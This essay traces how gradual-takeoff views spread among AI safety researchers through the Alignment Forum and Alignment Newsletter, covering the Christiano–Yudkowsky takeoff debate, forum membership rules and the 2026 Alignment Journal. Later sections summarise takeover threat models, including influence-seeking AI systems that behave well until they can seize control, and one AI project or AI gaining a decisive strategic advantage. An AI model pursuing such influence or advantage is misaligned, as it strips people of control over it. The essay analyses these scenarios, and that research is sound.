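# The Alignment Forum, the Alignment Newsletter and the spread of gradual-takeoff views among AI safety researchers

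## What researchers disagreed about in early 2018, and where they argued

The AI Alignment Forum and the Alignment Newsletter both began in 2018 as publications in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, sent out the newsletter's first issue on 9 April. In the newsletter he summarised recent research and often gave his opinion of it. The forum is a website for technical discussion of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. It opened in beta in July and launched fully on 29 October.

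An older and influential view in the field was that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a sudden jump. Over the four years after early 2018, many safety researchers came to expect gradual steps instead. The argument was well under way before the Alignment Forum or the Alignment Newsletter started. The two carried much of it during those years, but that alone doesn't show that they caused the shift.

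### Two pictures of takeoff

"Takeoff" is researchers' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Length matters because if takeoff lasts only a few days, rivals have no time to copy the leading project or organise against it. The project, or its AI, may then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world.

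Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, had argued for the fast end of that range since the 2000s. One of his arguments is that an AI good enough at AI research could redesign itself, and each new version would be better at designing the next. Another is that a modest change in design can greatly increase what a mind can do. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has much the same parts, yet only humans build nuclear plants. AI developers might make a similar change by accident. On this view, the world would look fairly ordinary until shortly before AI transformed it.

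Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the standard version of the opposing case, for a slow takeoff, in *Takeoff speeds*, published on his personal blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. He also argued that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. He concluded that very powerful AI should throw the world into upheaval before anyone builds overwhelmingly powerful AI. He guessed that AI able to produce 50% yearly growth would come years before AI able to produce 100%.

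Christiano thought the chimpanzee comparison was the best argument on the other side. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so that skill could increase suddenly as a side effect of selection for something else. He argued that AI companies would select for usefulness at every stage, so an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

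Yudkowsky first answered the essay at length in 2021, in a line-by-line discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He replied that chimpanzees are of little use because they lack general intelligence, and that a small addition to a chimpanzee's design evidently can produce a mind that masters whole new domains, whatever evolution was selecting for. He also challenged the second premise by asking where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. Their main disagreement was over whether having nearly all of a technology gives you anything close to nearly all of its effects. Christiano believed that the history of technology mostly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, while Yudkowsky believed that general intelligence would be an exception too.

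### A definition in growth figures

The essay also gives a definition of slow takeoff that others widely adopted. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate the world economy has reached, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

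The two invented series below both start with world output at 100 and end with the same explosive year, but only one meets the definition.

| Year | Steady climb: growth | Steady climb: output | Late jump: growth | Late jump: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 104 | 4% | 104 |
| 2 | 8% | 112 | 4% | 108 |
| 3 | 15% | 129 | 5% | 114 |
| 4 | 25% | 161 | 5% | 119 |
| 5 | 40% | 226 | 6% | 126 |
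| 6 | 70% | 384 | 8% | 137 |
| 7 | 120% | 845 | 120% | 300 |

In the steady climb, output more than doubles in four years, from 104 at the end of year 1 to 226 at the end of year 5, and does not double within a single year until year 7, so the takeoff is slow. In the late jump, output rises by only 26% over the four years before year 7 and then more than doubles in that year, so the takeoff is fast. A four-year stretch that includes year 7 does not count, because the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, nearly any growing economy would qualify as a slow takeoff, and at least one early reader took the definition that way and thought it was true by construction.

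"Slow" is an odd word for the steady climb, in which growth goes from 4% to 120% in six years. A small model in the comments on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, shows how fast AI can grow in a takeoff that still counts as slow. In the model, AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI was producing about one eighty-first of a unit and the total was about one. The total therefore roughly doubled in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes it a full doubling. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI was producing only an eighth of what humans do, and no four-year doubling would have preceded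 it. Tripling every year is therefore just slow enough to count as a slow takeoff.

So a gradual takeoff, in the sense that matters for this dispute, is one in which each system is only somewhat better than the last, roughly as past trends would suggest. It may still be very quick by the calendar. (Researchers later argued about whether "continuous" was a better word for it.)

Yudkowsky did not accept economic output as the measure of takeoff. In their 2021 exchange, he told Christiano that he expected growth of around 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, with no period of hectic growth first. He also expected regulation and slow institutions to keep even very good AI from affecting the output figures, since designing a vaccine faster helps little when most of the delay is bureaucratic. If he is right about institutions, something like the late jump could occur even if AI ability had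 risen smoothly throughout. The test measures economic effects, so a jump there is only indirect evidence of a jump in the technology.

On 23 February, one day before Christiano's essay, AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which used a measure closer to the technology itself. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can.) It treats a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend, and measures its size by the number of years of ordinary progress it delivers at once. Chess programs, for example, had a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years. AI Impacts had verified only about five technological jumps worth more than ten years, which it considered a very low rate, and it found none of the arguments for expecting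 AI to be different convincing. A weakness of the method is that someone must choose the measure and decide how to extend the old trend. Still, AI Impacts and Christiano had separately favored the gradual view.

### "Prosaic" and "gradual" are different claims

People often conflate Christiano's view of takeoff with his view of "prosaic" AGI. Since 2016 he had used this term for AGI that developers might build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes AI will be built with methods much like today's machine learning. In 2016 he claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, not that it was the likely outcome. He still thought it should be the largest focus of alignment research, partly because researchers could start on it immediately.

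*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* gives debate, imitation of humans, preference learning, and iterated distillation and amplification as examples of prosaic alignment. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices or ratings. In iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's own proposal, a person works on a problem with AI assistants, a new model learns to imitate the whole team, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round.

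MIRI's main programme, agent foundations, was quite different. It was mathematical research on what an ideal reasoning agent is and how one could be made safe, and it did not depend on neural networks. MIRI said it was aiming for goal systems and architectures that would still work in a machine that was better at creative problem-solving than its developers and could modify itself or build successors. Typical questions were how an agent can trust a successor it has designed, and how it should reason about what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.

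Whether AGI will come from present methods and whether it will come by small steps are separate questions, and people have defended or at least described all four pairs of answers:

- **Present methods, small steps.** Christiano's own picture. Neural networks keep improving, each generation is somewhat more useful than the last, and firms put each one to work.
- **Present methods, sudden jump.** Deep learning might already be the essential algorithm and lack only hardware and some adjustment. One would normally expect smooth progress from that, but AI Impacts noted that some people argue for a jump here too. A laboratory might, say, train a much larger network and find it far more capable than anything before it.
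- **New methods, small steps.** The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on takeoff in 2008 and was for years the best-known gradualist. As Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, recounts, Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which is about as far from machine learning as one can get.
- **New methods, sudden jump.** Rob Bensinger (2018), in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, quoted his MIRI colleague Nate Soares to roughly this effect. Soares expected different groups to build AI in different ways, and some of the new systems to improve extremely steeply when they first came online, much as Google's search engine did between not working and working a little.

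In practice, people who thought present methods were enough also tended to expect a gradual takeoff. If present methods are enough, the remaining inputs are mostly computing power, data and engineering, which tend to grow smoothly. A missing insight could plausibly cause a jump, because nobody has it until it is discovered. Research strategy also linked the two views. Under a gradual takeoff, researchers can learn from experiments on today's systems about the slightly better ones that follow, which makes prosaic work attractive. Somebody who expects no useful warning has more reason to want a theory beforehand. The field was also small enough for a few people to set the pattern, with Christiano on one side of both questions and most of MIRI on the other.

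This correlation makes the historical question harder to answer. A channel that carried a lot of machine-learning research could nudge readers towards gradualism even if it published nothing about takeoff, but the number of machine-learning papers it carried is weak evidence that it did.

### What the MIRI-style view contains

The "MIRI-style view" holds that takeoff is likely to be abrupt, that alignment is very hard, and that trial and error will not solve it. MIRI researchers tended to add that AI built by present methods is probably impossible to align, so someone must first understand intelligence much more deeply. These claims support one another, but none follows from the rest. Trial and error could fail in an abrupt takeoff because there may be no second try. It could also fail in a gradual takeoff if AI systems learn to hide their faults from testers, or if firms keep deploying faulty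 systems because each one is profitable. Christiano agreed, in the discussion of his essay, that neither kind of takeoff is strictly easier to survive.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a later interview recorded in August 2019, shows most clearly which disagreements were separate. Christiano put the expected loss to the future from failed alignment at about 10%, but warned that he had more or less made the number up. He expected his estimate to be lower than that of anyone at MIRI and higher than that of almost everyone else in the world. He gave at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem on paper in advance. The interviewers then asked how he would react to learning that prosaic AI is impossible to align. He said that even if anything built on extensions of existing techniques would definitely kill everyone, he would be less pessimistic than MIRI, because people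 might see the danger and decline to build it. He could therefore accept, at least hypothetically, that prosaic AI can't be aligned and still disagree with MIRI about the odds of catastrophe.

Christiano was also less certain of gradual takeoff than his role in the debate suggests, and told Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Researchers who "moved towards gradual takeoff" may have raised their probability of it from 30% to 60%, without necessarily giving up anything else in the MIRI-style view.

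### Where the argument took place

Before 2018, a researcher who wanted to follow these debates had to look in many places. LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, was the largest, but it covered rationality in general and its readership went well beyond alignment researchers. Researchers could post technical work on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened to the public in March 2015 after several months of private use, and which the Alignment Forum later replaced. It covered the problems in MIRI's technical agenda, and its first posts were mostly about decision theory, self-modification and the stability of goals. MIRI's critics could post there too, as Christiano did early on with a post about stable self-improvement, but it was an unlikely place to argue about economic growth or the safety of neural networks. OpenAI and DeepMind announced safety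 work on their own blogs, individuals wrote on theirs, and much of the discussion stayed in private documents and conversations.

Discussion of the two February pieces was scattered across several sites. Christiano wrote the long essay for his blog and a short version for Facebook, and LessWrong carried the short version with a link. Yudkowsky first commented on the AI Impacts piece on Twitter. Bensinger copied those comments to LessWrong so that people could link to them, and added remarks by Soares from a private conversation. Katja Grace of AI Impacts then answered on Facebook. Yudkowsky's comments were short, and he said he hoped to write more. In 2019 Bensinger was still explaining that MIRI had not had time for a thorough reply and that nobody should take its silence for agreement. Anyone reading about takeoff in those years, including an editor with no preference for either side, would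 therefore have found a full written case for the gradual view and only fragments of a direct answer to it.

*Takeoff speeds* came out more than six weeks before Shah's first newsletter and eight months before the forum's full launch, so neither channel can have originated the argument. It was also changing minds without them. One reader of the LessWrong copy reported moving towards continuous takeoff, while another moved away from it, having expected a stronger case from Christiano. The channels could still have tilted the debate afterwards. That would require two things to be true, and the record could count against either. The first is that the forum and the newsletter favoured gradual, machine-learning-based views in what they carried or how they presented it. One can check this by comparing what they carried with what researchers were writing at the time, and their summaries with the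 originals. The second is that the tilt changed what researchers believed, beyond what Christiano's arguments and progress in AI would have done anyway.

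## Admission: who could post, vote and be seen on the Alignment Forum

Whoever runs a discussion site can give some views an advantage before any argument starts, by choosing who may post and whose votes count. A small group made those choices on the Alignment Forum. If they had favoured machine learning researchers, the forum would probably have leaned towards a gradual takeoff, because those researchers often expected one.

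### How a post reached the forum

Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, the team that ran LessWrong, built the forum. Arnold announced the beta on 10 July 2018, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *AI Alignment Forum*. A few administrators invited researchers, and nobody else could post or comment. By the launch in October the forum had 50 to 100 members, and the team estimated that the same number of people worked in the field. It expected to add others rarely and slowly. It planned to recruit four moderators who could also invite people, one each from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group to which Shah belonged.

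The forum shared its accounts and database with LessWrong. Every forum post and comment was automatically crossposted to LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply. The two sites kept separate karma, the score users earn from other people's votes. As Habryka explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), LessWrong displayed a main score combining votes from both sites and a second score from the forum alone. Forum readers saw only the forum score, which the team hoped would more closely track the opinion of technical researchers.

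Suppose a programmer with no connection to any of these groups wrote a good post about reward learning in November 2018. She could not put it on the forum, so she posted it on LessWrong. Readers there could vote and comment at once, but their votes and comments did not appear on the forum. The post would stay only on LessWrong unless a forum member promoted it, which any member could do without asking anyone else. (During the beta, only administrators could.) Once promoted, the post appeared on the forum with its forum karma, which votes from ordinary LessWrong readers did not affect. She still owned the post and could answer members' comments on it. She could also start to earn forum karma, and her own votes now changed the forum's totals, but she still could not start a new post there. If members kept promoting her work and voting for it, the system would recommend her to the moderators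 as a possible member.

As far as Habryka could tell, a few users did almost all of this promoting and most did very little. He said this in the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a complaint that the researcher Peter Hase published in 2021. He was answering a member who had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, didn't think of promoting as something members did, and asked whether much of it actually happened. Habryka also mentioned that most people with posts on the forum were not members. Their posts were there because someone else had decided to admit them.

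### Why the founders widened MIRI's forum

The founders replaced MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum partly because it was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. They also thought that AI research had changed. They called agent foundations "one particular paradigm", and it seemed important to them that researchers in other paradigms be in contact with each other. The people who ran the old forum had discussed the plan with the LessWrong team for several months before the beta.

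The team imported everything from the old forum, including MIRI's work, and redirected the old web addresses to the new copies. The old forum was meant for posts on topics such as how an agent can trust its successor. But on the new one, the team welcomed anything a researcher might bring up with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop, so those posts had to compete for votes with posts about training neural networks, and many of the voters worked on other topics.

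MIRI's share of the discussion was therefore bound to fall. It had been nearly all of the discussion on a site devoted to MIRI's agenda, so any widening of admission would have reduced it, even one that still gave MIRI far more room than its share of the field's researchers. It also fell later because MIRI cut back on publishing, which had nothing to do with admission. To show that the design favoured prosaic work, one would need signs that the founders gave prosaic researchers more room than their place in the field warranted, or made entry harder for MIRI's side.

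### Did the design favour prosaic work?

The best direct evidence of what the early members wanted is a survey the team sent to everyone it had invited to the open beta. The team asked them to imagine seeing one post a day and to rate how often they would want to see each kind. A rating of 1 meant once a year, 2 once every three or four months, 3 once every month or two, 4 once every week or two, and 5 a third of all posts. The team received 34 replies.

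| Kind of post | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| New theory typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning work typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, assumptions and agendas | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion of interesting topics with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
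| Informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| AGI forecasting with no unusual relevance to alignment | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

The 34 people rated theory slightly higher than machine learning, but the gap is too small to mean much. If seven of them had rated machine learning one point higher, the gap would have disappeared. The team published only the means, so the spread is unknown. If the difference between a person's two ratings typically varied by about one point from person to person, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.17, nearly as large as the gap. The preference for either kind of research over general AGI forecasting is about two points, which is too large for any plausible spread to explain.

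The sample probably also overrepresents the keenest invitees. If the team invited about as many people as later became members, between a third and two thirds of them replied. The team had also picked the invitees, so we can't infer from the survey what alignment researchers in general wanted, let alone machine-learning researchers who had never heard of the forum. That matters less here because the invitees were the people who would vote and promote. Their replies are decent evidence that the first gatekeepers did not prefer machine-learning work to theory. They are weaker evidence about agent foundations, because the survey grouped MIRI's theory with CHAI's, and someone could have liked one much more than the other.

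Forecasting scored 2.2, but the question excluded forecasting that was unusually relevant to alignment, and few forecasting topics are more relevant than takeoff speed. The low score therefore doesn't show a lack of interest in takeoff. A post about takeoff fits better under core background questions, which scored 3.3, or perhaps under research assumptions, which scored 4.1. The invitees wanted some discussion of this sort, though apparently less of it than new research.

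The launch material was similarly mixed. The team arranged three "sequences", series of linked posts that it hoped would become a major part of how new people got into the field. The launch announcement on MIRI's blog lists all three:

- *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, on the problems an agent faces when it is itself a part of the world it has to reason about.
- *Iterated Amplification*, by Christiano, on his proposal for training AI systems with the help of earlier ones.
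- *Value Learning*, written and compiled by Shah, on the idea that an AI could learn what people value and act on it.

The sequences were to supply about one post a day in total for six to eight weeks. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) included Christiano's old essay on prosaic AI alignment in the part that set out the problem. A newcomer in late 2018 would have found the main case for prosaic work and MIRI's introduction to its research on the same site, published within weeks of each other. This was a big gain for prosaic work over the old forum. MIRI's sequence came first, and one sequence out of three was not obviously too small a share for MIRI given its place in the field.

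*Embedded Agency*'s place at the top of the list may have mattered. The forum's updated FAQ, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), still listed it first among the introductory reading and added a fourth sequence, *AGI Safety from First Principles* by Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind. One reader later commented that he had found this list in late 2021 and taken it quite literally. He began with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top, found it a confusing introduction to alignment, and didn't realise for a while that there was anything important to read beyond the four sequences. He is only one reader, as he pointed out, but his case shows how such a list can steer someone. It led him to MIRI and possibly put him off.

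MIRI was also very visible in the forum's first months. On the day the beta opened, participants in MIRI's summer fellowship turned their ideas into posts, and so many appeared that one reader asked whether they were imports or the normal volume. The organisers hadn't expected so many, since the same exercise had produced about two the year before, and several readers complained that they couldn't digest them all at once. On launch day, MIRI's newsletter listed six new forum posts, five of them about decision theory and related parts of agent foundations. MIRI chose that list, so it doesn't show the forum's overall mix, but plenty of agent foundations work was clearly being posted there.

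The gatekeepers had no obvious reason to be hostile to MIRI either. MIRI had helped build the site, and Habryka thanked it in the launch announcement. He and his colleagues had come to alignment through the community around Yudkowsky's writing. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a funding appeal, Habryka recounts that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had stopped maintaining LessWrong around 2012, that it was basically dead by 2016, and that he decided to rebuild it in 2017. One of the forum's administrators later recalled that when the forum opened, basically everyone in alignment had read Yudkowsky's early essays on rationality.

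The clearest sign of bias in admission suggests that it worked against machine learning research. In the 2021 discussion, Habryka told Hase, who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), that the team had considered him for membership and decided he did not yet meet the bar. Habryka then conceded that the administrators might have "a particular blindspot" about interpretability research. He said interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues much more easily than people doing work like agent foundations, so he missed a lot of what they did, and he thought the other moderators did too. He had recently come to think interpretability was more important, and said he might end up feeling silly about the decision.

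This is one administrator speculating about his own blind spot in the case of one applicant, but the mechanism is plausible and probably applied more widely. Theorists with no other outlet had good reason to write on LessWrong, where the forum's curators would see them, while a machine-learning researcher could have a successful career without ever posting there. In 2018 the design probably favoured MIRI's kind of work slightly, and there is no good evidence that it favoured prosaic work. It did give Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, a prominent place from the first day, though he would have had a strong claim to one under almost any policy that aimed to cover the field.

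### Objections to a closed forum

Some LessWrong users disliked the arrangement from the start. On the day of the beta, one complained that it made status differences on the site even more explicit, with special tags and votes for people the moderators had approved, and asked the team at least not to rub it in. Another hoped that all users would one day be able to define their own karma scores and their own views of LessWrong, so that the Alignment Forum would be just the view limited to one particular set of people.

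The fuller objection came from Hase, who had tried to join the forum while he was writing a review of interpretability research with Owen Shen, a member. He applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing. In December Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested that they post the review on LessWrong so that the moderators could promote it. They declined, since Shen could post it on the forum directly. Hase applied a third time, again without a reply. A week before the review came out in April 2021, he learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators promoted them. Shen then had to post the review and answer the comments, because Hase could not reply on the forum to comments about his own work. (Habryka called that last part a bug and promised to fix it.)

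Hase argued that the forum was losing people who would have contributed, and that the wider AI community would take the field less seriously if it found out how hard it was to join the forum. Many academics already saw long-term AI safety as a fringe concern. He also thought it strange to make researchers go through a site about rationality to discuss AI safety. He did not want his review to appear only on LessWrong, where his academic readers would not know what to make of it.

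Habryka apologised for the silence and defended the design. He wrote that almost all the researchers consulted during planning had said they would not take part in an open forum, because open forums fill up with poor comments. Closed membership was nearly the whole point of the forum for them. He compared members to journal editors rather than authors, because any member could promote other people's work. He also thought the link with LessWrong had kept the forum alive, since earlier alignment forums had mostly failed to attract enough users to sustain themselves, and many of the researchers he most wanted were already reading LessWrong.

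According to the copy of the application form quoted under Hase's post, the forum accepted very few new members, and applicants should usually post to LessWrong instead. The team never answered applications individually and considered them only when it next decided to invite people. Hase had reasonably expected a reply, since the form had a submit button.

They disagreed most sharply about how the forum compared with academic publishing. Habryka thought the barrier was much lower than at a journal because anybody could write a LessWrong post, get comments immediately and perhaps see it promoted within a day. Hase replied that anybody can also submit a paper to a conference and get a decision on it, and that he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get his post onto the forum. Both could well be right. LessWrong was easier for someone outside academia, as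 Habryka noted, while a doctoral student in machine learning already knew how conferences worked and had a reputation to protect among people who go to them. The LessWrong route therefore disproportionately discouraged machine learning academics.

Shah distinguished between the forum being closed to readers and being closed to writers. He thought it had made alignment research far easier for the public to read than most academic discussion. After following the argument, he accepted that it was also easier for outsiders to contribute to, but he expected academics to think the opposite. Before reading the exchange, he hadn't thought of a LessWrong post as a submission to the forum, even though he had written one of the launch sequences. If he didn't know about this route, many outsiders can't have known about it either.

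One person who helped design the forum thought the system was clearly not working. He said it was hard to tell who would make a good member, so the administrators had kept the standards high and therefore vague, and had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. He was still wary of opening the forum up, because it is easier to loosen entry later than to remove people once quality has dropped.

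Habryka had worried that a submission queue would take too much work, and that people would resent spending weeks on a post only to see it rejected. But he sketched one during the discussion, and the team introduced it that August. Non-members could now submit posts and comments on the forum itself. A submission appeared on LessWrong immediately, and within three days the administrators would accept it for the forum or reject it with at least one sentence of explanation.

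### The forum since 2021, and a journal for theory

By the time of the 2021 FAQ, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or nearly two posts and about eight comments a day. The 34 survey respondents had predicted one post and three comments a day, but they were predicting only their own activity, so they may not have been far wrong. The forum still had only 50 to 100 full members. The FAQ's three examples of top-voted posts included the opening post of MIRI's *Embedded Agency* and a post by Christiano, so members' votes had not hidden the work of either.

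According to that FAQ, which is still on the website, doing alignment research professionally, even very well, is not enough for membership. The administrators are likely to make an offer only once several existing members are excited about someone's work. An independent board with representatives from the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions. Relying on members' enthusiasm tends to preserve the forum's original mix of tastes, because members are more likely to get excited about work that resembles their own. In 2018, many members liked theory.

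The forum's administrators have become less sure of its purpose as the field has grown. Some years after the launch, one of them said the team had never meant it to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and he considered renaming it, starting a broader forum or closing it. He also wished newcomers had somewhere else to go, so that LessWrong could keep its own culture. The forum remains open and is run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that also runs LessWrong. Lightcone asked donors for about $2 million to keep all its projects running through 2026.

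In 2018 the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum now offered much faster and more comprehensive peer review. In 2026 another group decided that the field needed a journal. The journal's managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, announced in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) that it would start with foundational research, such as the theory of agents and formal safety proofs. They wanted work that deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but that machine-learning conferences are unlikely to accept, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score.

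In their April 2026 plans, they named the Alignment Forum as one of the venues that fell short. They wrote that a few papers there attract deep scrutiny, but all but the most popular work often goes without thorough expert review. They proposed paying reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper, and publishing a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses alongside the usual abstract. Voting is quick and free, but a member can vote without checking a proof. The 2018 founders had counted on votes and comments to serve much of the purpose of peer review, but by this account the system worked well only for popular posts.

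By September 2026 the journal had begun to invite papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. *The Alignment Journal* (2026) asks for claims that would still matter if you deleted any particular model, dataset or benchmark, and it lists agent foundations among the especially welcome subjects. The editors will reject without review both benchmark papers and interpretability papers that only report what somebody found in a model. Christiano is on the advisory board, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, is one of the senior editors. A commenter on the first announcement thought "theoretical AI safety" would describe the scope better than "alignment".

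The journal's rules openly favour theory, while the forum's rules never favoured either side. The journal's editors blame the lack of venues for theory mainly on machine-learning conferences, which have always been a poor fit for work like MIRI's. They don't claim that the forum had pushed theory out since 2018, though the need for such a journal might suggest it.

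## What the forum's posts on takeoff claimed

Both sides of the takeoff debate could publish on the Alignment Forum from the start, but its best-known posts on the subject don't divide neatly into two camps. Several writers accepted that AI would improve gradually but disagreed about whether a single project could still take over the world, whether people could fix dangerous systems as they appeared, and whether anyone would get a useful warning. Researchers discussed all these questions as "slow" or "continuous" takeoff, which made it easy to accept one claim and feel committed to the rest.

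### Disaster without a sudden jump

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways in which people could lose control of the future without any AI system suddenly surpassing the others. In one, firms and governments use machine learning, which is good at pursuing whatever people can measure, to raise profits or reported satisfaction, and these measures slowly drift away from what people wanted. By the time anyone objects, AI systems run so much of the economy that nobody can steer it.

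The other begins when training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is often a good way to score well. These systems behave properly as long as doing so helps them gain influence, and society comes to rely on them. Then a shock, such as a war or natural disaster, makes many of them fail together, and people cannot regain control.

Both stories assume that competition pushes people to keep deploying systems they only partly understand. Neither assumes anything about whether AI ability will break from its trend. A reader could therefore agree with Christiano about takeoff and still expect a catastrophe, even a fairly sudden one.

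### Could one project still pull ahead?

Many people drew a more comforting conclusion from gradual takeoff, that it was unrealistic to expect one AI project to explode in ability by itself. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, opened with a version of this argument that he had heard "on several occasions". Its supporters rejected the single-project scenario because they thought big technological jumps were rare and no single project was likely to out-innovate the rest of the world. They expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading with and copying one another, and coalitions forming against any leader. They often cited Christiano in support.

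The passage suggests that by August 2019 gradualism was a familiar position in Kokotajlo's circle, with stock arguments and a recognised authority. It is weak evidence for anything broader. He did not say how many people he had heard or who they were, he wrote the paraphrase himself to argue against it, and people tend to remember views they disagree with. He also wrote the post at MIRI's summer programme, whose participants had posted heavily on the forum on its first day, and he had heard Christiano speak there the week before, so people in that setting were unusually likely to know Christiano's views. The passage also does not show where they had learned those views.

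Matthew Barnett, another writer on the forum, had a similar impression later that year. He thought many people now rejected a sudden takeoff without sharing Robin Hanson's views, and he saw Christiano and AI Impacts as leading this group. But he was writing to correct misunderstandings of the gradual view, so he evidently thought many readers did not yet understand it.

Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would gain the ability to take over the world. His argument had four premises:

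- During the industrial era, a 30-year technological lead over everyone else would have been enough to conquer the world.
- If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks in proportion, to between 3 years and 0.3 years.
- Leads of that size are fairly common in technology today.
- A leading AI project could hold on to such a lead for several years.

For the first premise he borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He added that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. For the last premise he argued that a company leaks far less than a whole economy, and that faster research need not make spying or leaking proportionally faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and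 still took four more years to build a bomb. He also did not expect a leading project to be forced to sell its discoveries, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

The table converts between leads in the two eras.

| Speed-up over the Industrial Revolution | Lead worth 30 industrial years | Worth of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years |
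| 30 times | 1 year | 15 years |
| 60 times | 6 months | 30 years |
| 100 times | 0.3 years | 50 years |

In Kokotajlo's illustrative scenario, the leader starts a year ahead and its lead narrows to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but the speed-up he assumed gives only 5 to 50 years. By his standard, six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster. This error weakens the scenario but not the general argument, since a longer lead would still be enough.

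Christiano disputed the last premise in the comments. A company that sells access to its technology can spend the proceeds on developing it further, so a company that hoards its discoveries should fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors often support unprofitable projects for years. Another commenter replied that in an economy growing that quickly, at least a tenth of all output would probably go into AI research, and not even Google could afford to invest that much without seeking some short-term profit. Kokotajlo came to see the force of these objections, because anyone who could afford the leading project one year would be much poorer than the backers of the next year's. He turned instead to governments, which could tax the booming economy and put the revenue into a secret project. Christiano had already agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and win a war easily,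 but he doubted that a company could.

Another objection was that the 30-year figure came from large countries, while a project spending a billion dollars a year is only about one part in 100,000 of the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with a smaller share of the region's income and population than that, and ruled it three years later.

None of the commenters, as far as he could tell, noticed the mistake that he found himself a few months after writing the post. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage.)

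Suppose the leading project has 30 ideas its closest rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, mostly from public research. The leader is then three years ahead. If research speeds up tenfold everywhere, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas the rival lacks. Now suppose the leader also gains about 100 ideas a year, and a tenth of them are its own discoveries. It adds 10 secret ideas a year, so it would take 27 years to reach 300, even if the rival kept nothing secret.

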